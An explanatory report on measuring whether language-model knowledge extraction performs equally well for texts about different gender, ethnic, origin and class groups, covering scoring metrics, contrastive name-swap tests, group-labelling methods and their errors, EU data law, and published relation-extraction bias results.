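# Testing whether language models extract knowledge equally well for different groups of people

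## What knowledge extraction is and how it can fail some groups more than others

Knowledge extraction means converting ordinary text into structured records that a computer can search and count. A hospital may want to know which patients lack housing, or a news archive may want to know who runs which company, but these facts are written in sentences rather than listed in a table. The usual record is a triple, a single fact in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Ada Obi, occupation, engineer). Triples joined together make a knowledge graph, a kind of database that question-answering programs use.

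Language models can produce such records from a written instruction, but they make mistakes, and they may make more of them for some groups than for others. If a model misses women's jobs more often than men's, the database it fills will underrepresent working women, even if its average accuracy is high.

### From a sentence to triples

Take the sentence "Ada Obi, an engineer born in Lagos, married Tunde Bello and lives in Leeds." An extractor has to recognise the entities in it, here two people and two places. It has to link each one to the right database entry, which takes some care, since Lagos is a city in Nigeria and also a town in Portugal. Then it assigns relations from a schema, the list of relations and entity types that the database allows. With a schema that covers jobs, birthplaces, marriages and homes, the right output is four triples:

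- (Ada Obi, occupation, engineer)
- (Ada Obi, place of birth, Lagos)
- (Ada Obi, spouse, Tunde Bello)
- (Ada Obi, residence, Leeds)

These four are the gold annotation, the records that human annotators say the text supports. Annotators have to interpret "supports" strictly. *Text2KGBench-LettrIA*, a benchmark of 4,860 annotated sentences by Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues, allows only what a sentence states. In "Lettria was founded in Paris, France", Paris is labeled only as a place because the sentence doesn't call it a city. The same rule matters for fairness, because what people of a certain sex or origin usually do for a living is not evidence about Ada Obi.

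Older systems used a separate component for each step, which engineers either wrote as rules or trained on labelled examples. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (Bian, 2025) describes how errors accumulate in such pipelines. If the first component fails to recognise "Ada Obi" as a name, no later component can recover any of the four triples. A prompted language model instead receives the text, the schema and the desired format in one instruction and returns all the triples together. Some designs omit the schema and let the model define its own relations.

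Prompting a model avoids the labelling and training, but it has tended to be less accurate than using a model trained for the task. Plu and colleagues prompted 2025 commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and none reached an F1 of 0.70 on entities (F1 is a combined accuracy score, defined below). Most of the much smaller models they trained for the task passed 0.80. On relations, the best prompted model scored 0.71 and the best trained one 0.83. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, found a similar gap on a standard set of annotated documents, where a prompted Gemma 4 scored 0.70, compared with a published 0.80 for a trained system.

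Jourlin's experiment also shows that the same model can get very different results depending on how it is set up and scored. With a minimal prompt, 98% of Gemma 4's answers were too malformed for the scoring program to read, and F1 was 0.04. A detailed prompt, an enforced output format and more tolerant matching of relation names raised F1 to 0.70. A test should therefore evaluate the extractor, meaning the model together with its prompt, schema and settings. The result may not hold for another extractor built on the same model.

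### Three errors and what they do to the scores

Precision is the share of extracted triples that are right, and recall is the share of gold triples that the extractor found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision with a recall of 0.10 gives an F1 of only 0.18.

An extractor can miss a fact in the example sentence, choose the wrong relation or invent a fact, and each error shows up differently.

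| Output for the example sentence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupation triple is missing | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Leeds appears as place of birth instead of residence | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four triples are right, plus an invented employer | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 |

A wrong relation counts as two errors, a false triple and a missing true one. Leaving out a fact and making one up lower F1 by almost the same amount. An extractor could therefore score about the same on texts about two groups while it leaves out facts about one and makes up facts about the other, so comparisons between groups need separate precision and recall scores.

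Models seem to invent facts fairly rarely when they work from a supplied text. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research system that builds a knowledge graph as it searches, reports a check of 6,014 extracted triples. Only 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 2.4% in total had any kind of fault. But this sort of check covers only the triples that were extracted, so it cannot detect facts the extractor missed.

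Extraction can miss a fact when the model finds a relation but does not report it. In *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral sentences with two marked entities and asked them to reason step by step, then choose one relation from a fixed list. Sometimes the reasoning included a fitting relation that was not on the list, such as "shareholder of", but the final answer was still "no relation". Aguda and colleagues call this conservative bias. Their main finding is that it occurs twice as often as hallucination, which they define as returning a relation that the text or the list does not support.

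That ratio is less reliable than it sounds. It holds for Mistral on news and web text at one setting (15.6% against 7.8%), but the order is reversed for GPT-4 on the same collection (8.0% against 15.5%). The two rates also have different denominators. Hallucination is a share of all answers, while conservative bias is a share only of the answers in which the model fell back on "no relation" or a similar least-bad option. When both are converted to shares of all answers, using the paper's definitions, conservative bias is more common than hallucination in only three of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Human annotators had also labelled every test sentence "no relation", so the models lost no recall by agreeing with them. The study does show that models identified relations and then left them out of the final label, so someone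 who saw only that label would not know the relations had been found.

Whether a model misses information or returns too much can depend on the task. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four open models on 52 research articles. When GPT-5.4 had to fill one descriptive field, such as the country of a study, its precision and recall were nearly equal (70.9% and 71.3%). On fields about variables and statistical methods, it returned too much, with 69.9% precision and 78.6% recall. When it had to compile a complete list of study details across papers, its errors were mostly omissions, with 94.8% precision and 86.9% recall. On some lists, several models switched from missing items to over-reporting them when they read the papers one at a time.

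Omissions are not always more common than false extractions, but they are harder to see, which is a better reason to measure recall. A reader can compare a false triple in the database with the source text, but a missing triple leaves nothing to compare. An empty occupation field looks the same whether the text named no job or the extractor overlooked it. A quality check that samples finished records would therefore pass an extractor that dropped half of all women's jobs. Detecting these omissions requires gold annotations made from the source text.

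### Being left out and being stereotyped

Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, illustrate the harm with two hypothetical Wikipedia articles. The articles state that Beatrice and Ben are both engineers, but the extractor returns the occupation only for Ben. If that happens across thousands of articles, the database ends up with fewer women engineers than the articles describe. A program that answers questions from the database will then leave Beatrice off a list of engineers, and anyone who uses the list to find speakers or job candidates will overlook her. In their tests, Gaut and colleagues found a clear gap for marriages, while the differences for occupation were small and went in both directions.

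*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, distinguishes allocational from representational harm. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. Representational harm covers insulting a group, distorting how it is portrayed, or leaving it out of the record. An omission can cause both kinds of harm. Beatrice's absence misrepresents who engineers are, and a patient whose lack of housing never reaches the structured record may not get a referral.

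Stereotyping is a different failure from omission. Suppose a text states only that Ada Obi works at a hospital, and the extractor returns "nurse", but for Adam Obi it returns "doctor". Recall may not change, and precision falls equally for both people. The harm lies in which false value the extractor returned, so a tester has to read the errors as well as count them. Fixing omissions may also conflict with fixing stereotyping, since a prompt that urges the model to return more could recover missing occupations but also let in more guesses.

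Correctly extracted facts can also lead to false conclusions about a group, and no test of an extractor can catch this. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph that contains only male US presidents. Every triple is true, but a program that generalises from them could conclude that a woman cannot hold the office. The extraction is correct, and the fault lies in how people use the record or in the history behind it.

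### Two questions a test can ask

A tester can compare texts about different groups and ask whether the scores differ. The standard to apply comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y = 1 when a fact is really there, Ŷ = 1 when the system reports it, and A for the group. Equality of opportunity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

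for groups a and b. In extraction, the left side is the share of true facts about group a that the extractor returns, which is simply its recall on that group. Gaut and colleagues apply the condition one relation at a time, so that a loss in spouses cannot hide behind good results for birth dates.

The condition does not require equal numbers of occupation triples about women and men. If articles about women name fewer jobs, an extractor that reads them correctly will return fewer. Output may differ between groups only as much as the facts in the texts do. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, equalized odds, which adds equal false positive rates. This standard fits tasks where the system labels a given pair of entities, but it fits free extraction badly. The number of facts a text does not support is unlimited, so the false positive rate has no usable denominator and precision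 has to be used instead.

Equal recall does not correct for information missing from the source text. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports the objection that equality of opportunity ignores how sex or race has already shaped people's access to opportunities. Similarly, if a biography never mentions a woman's profession, an extractor with perfectly equal recall will omit it too.

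A difference in recall between groups, called a group gap, is also hard to interpret. Gaut and colleagues concede that their results do not prove that the model is biased, since Wikipedia's authors write about women and men differently. For example, the sentences about men's marriages may have been easier to extract facts from.

A tester can change only the marker in a text, the word or detail that signals a group, and check whether the output changes. For example, if "Ada Obi, an engineer born in Lagos" becomes "Adam Obi, an engineer born in Lagos", the model should still extract the occupation triple. The original text, its variants and the gold annotation for each make up a contrastive test case. A change in output that comes from the marker alone is a marker effect.

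The two questions can have different answers. An extractor that makes more errors on long, winding sentences will show a group gap wherever one group's biographies contain more of them, even if names and pronouns have no effect on its output. If the texts about women happen to be easier, that can also offset a marker effect against women and leave no gap.

The method is older than language models. In job-application audits, researchers send employers pairs of applications that match except for a sign of the applicant's group, often the name, and count the replies. Counterfactual fairness applies a similar idea to algorithms, formally defining a decision about someone as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Replacing a word is a narrower test, because it changes only the name in Ada Obi's biography, while the whole biography might have read differently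 if she had been a man.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) brought matched pairs to language systems in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, calling the method causal testing. They took sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", swapped in "she", and measured how strongly a model connected the pronoun with the doctor in each version. Their measure of bias is the average of s(a) − s(b) over all pairs, where s is the model's score for each version. The same formula works for extraction. If s is 1 when the occupation triple appears and 0 when it does not, the average is the difference in recall between the two versions of the sentences. Lu and colleagues took absolute values when they combined occupations, because a bias towards "he" for doctors and one towards "she" for nurses would otherwise cancel.

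Researchers in language processing also build contrast sets by making small edits to existing test items to see whether a model follows the meaning. Those edits usually change the right answer. Whoever writes the variants for a fairness test has to make sure that the right answer stays the same, apart from the marker itself.

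## Choosing the groups and deciding who belongs to them

To compare recall on texts about women and men, a tester first has to decide which people in the texts are women and which are men. Writers of contrastive test cases have to make a similar decision about which group each marker signals. The available methods sort the same people differently, and a poor method can hide a real gap between groups or produce a false one.

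### Working back from the harm

Testers should choose groups by starting from the harm that poor extraction could cause. If a model extracts information from a news archive to build a directory of expert speakers, it may miss women and people with African names, so the tester needs to compare results by gender and name origin. If a hospital uses extraction to find patients who need a referral, the patients' housing matters more, and a list of attributes copied from discrimination law would often omit it.

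People in the affected group may know of harms that a tester would miss. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, surveyed 203 Jewish respondents about stereotypes they had encountered and turned the answers into a test for language models. They point out that StereoSet, an earlier bias test, covers only Christianity, Islam and Hinduism under religion, so it misses antisemitism. Their own survey also has gaps, since most respondents were white, American and Ashkenazi, and very few were Sephardi, Mizrahi or Persian Jews.

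How group membership should be defined also depends on the harm. A claim that women lose more of their records than men concerns real women, so membership should be based on how people describe themselves, which is the best evidence of who they are. For a marker effect, which concerns a signal in the text, membership should be based on the group the text suggests. An extractor has access to Ada Obi's name, her birthplace and whatever else the text mentions, but not to her own account of her ethnicity.

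| How the tester assigns people | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Members of a group losing records | Rare in news and biographies |
| Perception by readers | Different treatment because of a name or detail | Readers guess when they are unsure |
| Database entry | Gaps in records of well-known people | Mixed concepts and missing entries |
| Inference from a name | Gaps in large collections with no other data | Errors fall more heavily on some groups |

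Coders agree more often about people's gender than about their race. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had a research assistant code the gender and race of 300 political science authors from their public profiles. A second coder checked 75 of them and agreed with 97.1% of the gender codes and 86.7% of the race codes. The assistant could not determine race for 63 of the 300.

When a name's gender is unclear, readers may label it male by default. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) describes 17 user names that a gender-guessing program could not assign. Human readers labelled 14 of them male and 3 female. The program classified about 80% of the names in that sample as male, so some of the readers' guesses may well have been right.

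### Official categories and local ones

Official categories make results easier to compare, but they differ between countries and change over time. In March 2024 the US government revised Statistical Policy Directive 15, its standard for federal data on race and ethnicity. The revision merged the separate race and ethnicity questions into one and set seven minimum categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. People can choose more than one. A Lebanese American counted as White under the previous standard and can now be counted as Middle Eastern or North African. The 2021 census of England and Wales had 19 ethnic groups under five headings, and a Lebanese person there could be counted as Arab, under "other ethnic group".

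Neither scheme would help much with Indian or Lebanese newspapers. Everyone in a Bihar land register would be classed as Asian, so a tester would learn nothing about caste. Local categories are available for such cases. For example, *ℓBISG* (2026), which describes a method for predicting group membership from lists of names, uses a Lebanese voter file that includes religious sect.

Researchers often merge categories to get larger groups or to match their tools, and this can remove people from the results. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) reduced the nine self-reported race options in Florida's voter file to five, one of them "Other". Pipal and colleagues sampled 2,000 North Carolina voters who were American Indian, multiracial or of some "other" race, but had to leave them all out of the accuracy scores because none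 of the tools could return those categories.

### Two published definitions

Stranisci, Bassignana and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Biases in Relation Extraction*, linked the people in three extraction datasets to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and looked up their gender and place of birth.

Stranisci and colleagues take their gender labels from a single Wikidata field, which they say combines biological sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. They seem to be wrong about sexual orientation, since Wikidata calls the field "sex or gender" and has another for sexual orientation. Mixing sex and gender is still a problem, because "trans woman" is a separate value from "female", and a search for "female" alone misses trans women whose entries use the more specific value. The study found too few people outside the categories of men and women to analyse, so it compared only those two.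 That is reasonable given the sample size, but the results don't cover non-binary people. Contrastive cases avoid this limit, because a tester can write as many texts about invented non-binary people as the test needs.

For origin, Stranisci and colleagues compared the Global North with the Global South. They counted a country as part of the Global South if it was a former colony and scored below 0.8 on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Nepal was never a colony, and Ethiopia is usually not counted as one despite the Italian occupation of 1936 to 1941, so under a literal reading both belong to the Global North, along with Germany. China would also belong to the Global North. But they put the Global South at 80% of the world's population in one passage and 85% in another. Neither figure is possible without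 China, so they may have used a broader definition in places.

Birthplace is also a poor guide to ethnicity or upbringing. George Orwell and Rudyard Kipling were both born in British India and would count as Global South writers. Someone born in London to Nigerian parents would count as Northern, as would an Aboriginal Australian. Ada Obi would still count as Southern if she had moved to Leeds as a baby. Grouping people by birthplace could suit a test of whether an extractor handles Lagos as well as it handles London, but not a test about people with African names.

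Wikidata had no birthplace for 31% of the people in the largest dataset, 8% in the second and 11% in the third. In the largest, 18.9% of those with a known birthplace came from the Global South. The true share would be 13% if everyone with a missing birthplace came from the Global North, and 44% if they all came from the Global South. It is probably well inside that range, but the people with missing birthplaces may not resemble the rest, because people from poorly documented places seem more likely to have no birthplace listed.

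*IntersectionRE* (Layegh, Payberah and Matskin, 2025) takes citizenship from Wikidata and maps each country to one of five "ancestry" groups: African, Asian, European/Western, Latino/Caribbean and Middle Eastern. But citizenship is not the same as ancestry, and this mapping puts Toni Morrison in the same group as any other American, presumably European/Western. Migrants change groups when they naturalise, dual citizens need a tie-breaking rule, and Egyptians have to be assigned to either the African or the Middle Eastern group. If an extractor did worse on Black Americans, this would lower the European/Western score and make the gap with the African group look smaller. "Region of citizenship" would describe these groups more accurately.

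### Guessing a group from a name

When no database covers the people in a text, researchers often infer gender or race from names. US regulators have done this for years, because lenders generally may not record an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages. Their standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for a person with surname s who lives in area g:

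P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. The second is the share of group r who live in the area. The sum over all groups makes the probabilities add up to 1.

News articles and biographies rarely give an address, and surnames alone predict race poorly for some groups. In the North Carolina data of Pipal and colleagues, a surname-only tool labelled 82% of Black voters as White. Adding first names helps, and US data on them has improved. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the Census Bureau's April 2026 release gives racial distributions for 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, for 53,616 first names.

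Language models can also guess a person's group from their full name, often more accurately. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on equal numbers of Florida voters from four racial groups. The model classified 83.8% of them correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. But overall accuracy can hide very large differences between groups. Among Lebanese voters, the same model correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics. In India, it recognised 97.3% of Scheduled Caste landowners in Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, but only 48.0% of Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan, where they mostly don't.

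Tools also leave many people without a label, and some groups more often than others. Pipal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model labelled only half of them, and it was right for 89.3% of those, the best rate of any tool tested. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters, 71% of Asian voters, 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters. Its high accuracy came largely from labelling the easier cases, since another tool, pyethnicity, reached 94.1% when it labelled only the half of voters it was most confident about.

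The wording of the request also mattered. In a trial on 200 names, an academic framing raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82% but lowered its accuracy from 80% to 61%. A request for "ethnic or cultural background" produced labels for only 1% of names.

Missing labels can distort a comparison even when the remaining labels are right. Among Black voters, Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older people. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6.0 years, mostly because of which voters had no label. An extraction test could go wrong in the same way. If the labeling tool skips unusual names and the extractor also struggles with them, the results will leave out the people for whom the extractor works worst.

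Gender has the same problem, especially for names written in a different alphabet. On 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, Haiku assigned a gender to 8.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 28.4%. A group of "women" built from romanised names will therefore contain few Chinese women. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) shows that people have similar difficulty. In its experiment, 750 Americans chose scholars for a publicity campaign. Some were then told what share of their choices were women, and everyone chose one more scholar. The feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. For women from Eastern countries, the share rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, which could be chance. Participants in China and South Korea showed the same pattern, so unfamiliarity with the names doesn't explain it.

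Even if every person gets a label, wrong labels usually shrink the measured gap. Xin and colleagues prove a general version for regression, but two groups are enough to see why. Suppose recall is 0.90 on texts about group A and 0.70 on texts about group B. If 90% of the people labelled A really belong to A, and 70% of those labelled B really belong to B, the measured figures are

A: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88

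B: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76

The measured gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one less than the sum of the two shares of correct labels.

This assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the extractor's mistakes. When they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. Dasanaike notes that BISG tends to misclassify minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as White, which leaves poorer people over-represented among the minorities it labels correctly. Part of a measured racial gap could then be due to class.

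Statistical corrections are available, but they may not suit extraction. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, a correction called BIRDiE came within 0.03 of the true gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration (0.529), while treating each tool's best guess as fact understated the gap by 36% to 65%. But BIRDiE assumes that the name has no bearing on the outcome once race and place are known. An extractor reads the name, and how names affect its output is one of the things being tested.

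A tester who has to infer groups from names should check the labels on a sample of people whose identity is known, and report how many people in each group got no label. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) at least reports the overall share without a label, 7.46% of 17,772 authorships, and describes its labels as name-based classifications rather than observations of anyone's identity.

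### Social class

Class needs separate treatment because its usual measures (income, education, occupation and housing) often rank the same person differently. A doctoral student may have very little money, and a retired builder who left school at fifteen may own a house outright. If a tester sorts people into "high" and "low" class, the result may depend on where the tester places people like these. It is better to choose the measure most closely related to the harm and name the groups after it, for example "patients in temporary housing".

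Texts rarely provide all four measures. A biography usually mentions a job, while a clinical note may mention a shelter but no job. If a tester assigns class using whichever measures each text provides, the class groups will partly reflect document type. Databases don't help much either. Layegh and colleagues say they could reliably get only gender and ancestry from outside sources such as Wikidata.

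Occupation and housing are also facts that the extractor is supposed to return. If a variant changes "lives in a flat" to "lives in a hostel", the correct housing record changes too, so a different housing record is not evidence of bias. The tester has to check whether the extractor still returns the other facts in the text, such as the patient's diagnosis or job.

### Combined groups and small numbers

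An extractor can do well on women overall and on Asian people overall but badly on Asian women. Detecting this requires intersectional subgroups, which combine two or more attributes, and these quickly become small. Two genders, five ancestries and three classes make 30 subgroups, so 600 texts spread evenly give each subgroup 20. If each text contains one fact and the extractor finds 16 of the 20, recall is 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92.

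Real collections represent groups very unevenly. In the news dataset that Layegh and colleagues used, 61.7% of records were about European/Western men and 0.3% were about African women. A random sample of 600 records would include roughly 370 about European/Western men and two about African women.

Such a small cell can dominate a summary score. Layegh and colleagues measured disparity as the average difference in F1 across all pairs of their ten subgroups, and reported that extra synthetic training data cut it from 0.226 to 0.080 on the news data. F1 for African women rose from 0.000 to 1.000, a jump that a handful of test records can produce. Without that subgroup, disparity was 0.071 before the extra data was added and 0.078 afterward.

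Layegh and colleagues offer a useful way to find groups with too few texts before testing. They set a minimum share for every group and search for the broadest groups that fall below it. If the minimum is 30% and women make up 20% of 600 texts, reaching the minimum takes 86 more texts about women. Their formula gives only 60 because it ignores that the new texts also make the dataset larger. Filling a broad gap also may not improve the narrower groups inside it, although Layegh and colleagues say it does so automatically. All the new texts could be about European women, for example, so a tester who cares about Asian women should set a target for them directly.

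Contrastive cases can cover all 30 combinations of groups equally, but 20 seed texts with 30 variants each are still only 20 independent texts. Generating more sentences doesn't solve this. Felkner and colleagues built 58,816 sentence pairs from their survey but had too few answers about particular Jewish subgroups to report reliable figures for them. Choosing a few combinations in advance, based on a specific harm, makes more sense than testing all 30.

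### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Changing "Ada" to "Adam" is meant to show what the extractor would have done if she had been a man. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to this kind of reasoning in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), because it treats race like a drug that an experimenter could give to one of two otherwise identical people. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a social category that includes the history, living conditions and treatment that go with it. If everything else about a person has to stay the same, only skin colour or a name can change, and that is not what people mean by race.

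Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal models often represent sex as a variable that influences others, such as occupation. But if expectations about women's work are part of what makes "woman" a social category, sex and those expectations are not a separate cause and effect, so nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

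The usual reply is that a test of markers measures the effect of the markers, not of race itself. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), accept that race has many components and suggest studying those that an experimenter can vary, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Changing a name in a text and running the extractor again measures how that name affects that program, whichever theory of race is right.

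This reply seems right about the measurement, but testers still need a theory to decide which names stand for a group, and a name that suggests ethnicity may also suggest age or class. Studies of hiring also raise a dispute over which differences in treatment are wrongful. Tests of extraction mostly avoid that dispute, because if the text states that Ada Obi is an engineer, leaving out her occupation is an error whatever her sex or race. Testers can avoid most of the objection by describing the result as the effect of replacing one name with another, rather than the effect of being a woman.

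### Legal limits on group data

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Article 9 does not list gender, income or occupation, but the ordinary rules for personal data still cover them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in case C-184/20, that data can fall under Article 9 if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A tester who uses surnames to label living people by ethnicity is therefore probably processing sensitive data, even if some guesses are wrong. The GDPR does not apply to data about dead or invented people.

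The EU's AI Act lets some organisations process sensitive data to test for bias. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, to do this, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union, widened the permission in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems. They may process sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary to detect biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

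*Art. 4a AI Act*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows the use of sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, could not serve the purpose effectively. Contrastive cases about invented people are synthetic data, so a tester who only wants to know whether names change the output would struggle to justify collecting the ethnicity of real people. Collecting it is easier to justify for measuring a gap between groups in real records, because invented texts cannot show that gap.

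Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it. The AI Act's separate duty to examine data for bias applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, but the final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

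## Comparing scores on text about real people

Measuring a gap between groups is simple once a tester knows which group each person in a collection belongs to. The tester runs the extractor on texts about women and on texts about men, then compares the scores. Three published studies did this for relation extraction, which identifies how two entities are connected. All three tested extractors trained for the task, not prompted language models. The 2020 and 2024 studies are now dated, and the 2025 study used REBEL, a model released in 2021. Their scores are a poor guide to current models, but their designs still work for any extractor, and the lessons from their mistakes still apply.

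### The procedure

The comparison has four steps:

1. Collect texts about real people, with gold annotation for each text.
2. Attach group data to each person, usually from the person's Wikidata entry.
3. Run the extractor and compute precision and recall for each group, one relation at a time.
4. Subtract one group's score from the other's.

The main difficulty is getting accurate gold annotations. Many datasets rely on distant supervision, in which a program takes a triple from an existing database, such as (Ada Obi, spouse, Tunde Bello), finds sentences that mention both people and assumes that each one states the marriage. A sentence about the clinic they opened together would also get the spouse label. Facts missing from the database get no label, so correctly extracting an unrecorded job counts as an error and lowers the extractor's precision. If the database is missing more facts about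 women than about men, the annotation alone can create a gap between their scores. Human annotators therefore need to check at least the test set.

A newer way to build the gold records is to pool the output of several coders. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, combined the claims of human and machine coders and checked each one against the sources. This removes false claims, but a fact that every coder overlooked never enters the pool, so missing it doesn't lower recall. If all the coders tend to overlook the same women's jobs, the measured gap will be too small.

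Wikidata is much better for the second step when comparing people by gender than by any other grouping. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined 6.5 million entries for people in August 2026 and found gender in 80% of them, citizenship in 38%, a birthplace in 36% and an ethnic group in 1.2%. People in extraction datasets tend to have fuller entries, but a test by ethnicity would still have to leave out nearly everyone.

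Relations need separate scores because texts about different groups contain different proportions of each kind of fact. In the New York Times training data that Stranisci and colleagues analysed, each woman had on average 0.21 triples linking her to another person, such as a spouse, while each man had 0.08. For membership of organisations, the averages were 0.28 for women and 0.74 for men. A single recall score for each sex would therefore partly measure whether links to other people are harder to extract than memberships.

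A marriage triple also involves two people. Stranisci and colleagues appear to count a triple for a group if a member is either its subject or object. Under that rule, missing Ada Obi's marriage to Tunde Bello counts against both women and men, which shrinks the gap between their scores. It is better to assign each triple to the person the text is about.

### Gaps by relation

Gaut, Sun and colleagues built WikiGenderBias for the first of the three studies, *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction* (2020, the published version of their 2019 paper). The dataset has over 45,000 Wikipedia sentences and covers four relations: spouse, occupation, birth date and birthplace. The training labels came from distant supervision. Human annotators checked the test set, which is about a tenth of the data and has equal numbers of sentences about women and men. This balance makes the two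 scores similarly reliable, but the sentences about one gender may still be harder.

Gaut and colleagues tested eight trained models. For one of them, F1 on the spouse relation was 0.041 higher for men, and recall was 0.058 higher. At that rate, the model would miss 58 more marriages per 1,000 stated in texts about women than in texts about men. On birth dates, the F1 gap was only 0.004, and recall was equal. On birthplaces, recall was 0.017 higher for women. Birth dates leave little room for a gap because Wikipedia gives them in a nearly fixed form, usually in brackets after the name, while writers describe marriages in many more ways.

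To summarise the four relations, Gaut and colleagues introduced the Disparity Score, the average size of the F1 gap:

DS = (1 / number of relations) × Σ |F1 for men − F1 for women|

The F1 gaps for this model were 0.041, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.015. Their average is 0.016, which matches the published figure. The formula printed in the paper would give half that, so reproducing the published figure requires the plain average.

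The Disparity Score is easy to misread because it combines one relation's sizeable gap with three small ones. It also uses absolute values, so chance differences raise it instead of cancelling out. If the roughly 4,500 test sentences divide evenly across the relations and sexes, each F1 is based on about 560 sentences, and chance alone would produce a score of around 0.015. The spouse gap is harder to attribute to chance.

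Stranisci and colleagues extended the comparison to three datasets and to people's birthplaces, which they divided into Global North and Global South. They mapped the relations in each dataset onto ten broad types to make the results comparable. Women and people from the Global South were a small minority in all three training sets.

| Dataset | Texts | Source of the labels | Women | Global South |
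|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREDFM | Wikipedia | Wikidata, automatically | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| CrossRE | News, politics, science, music, literature, AI | Human annotators | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| NYT | New York Times | Freebase, automatically | 17.3% | 12.2% |

They then trained an extractor called ReLiK and measured its recall gap, which is recall on the minority group minus recall on the majority. A negative number means the extractor misses a larger share of the facts about women, or about people from the Global South. The table shows five of the ten relation types, with a dash where there were too few examples.

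| Relation type | Women: SREDFM | Women: CrossRE | Women: NYT | South: SREDFM | South: CrossRE | South: NYT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position held | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Member of an organisation | −0.12 | −0.10 | – | – | −0.10 | – |
| Link to a place | −0.09 | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.23 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Link to another person | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.17 | +0.15 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
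| Contribution to a work | +0.03 | −0.01 | – | +0.04 | −0.30 | – |

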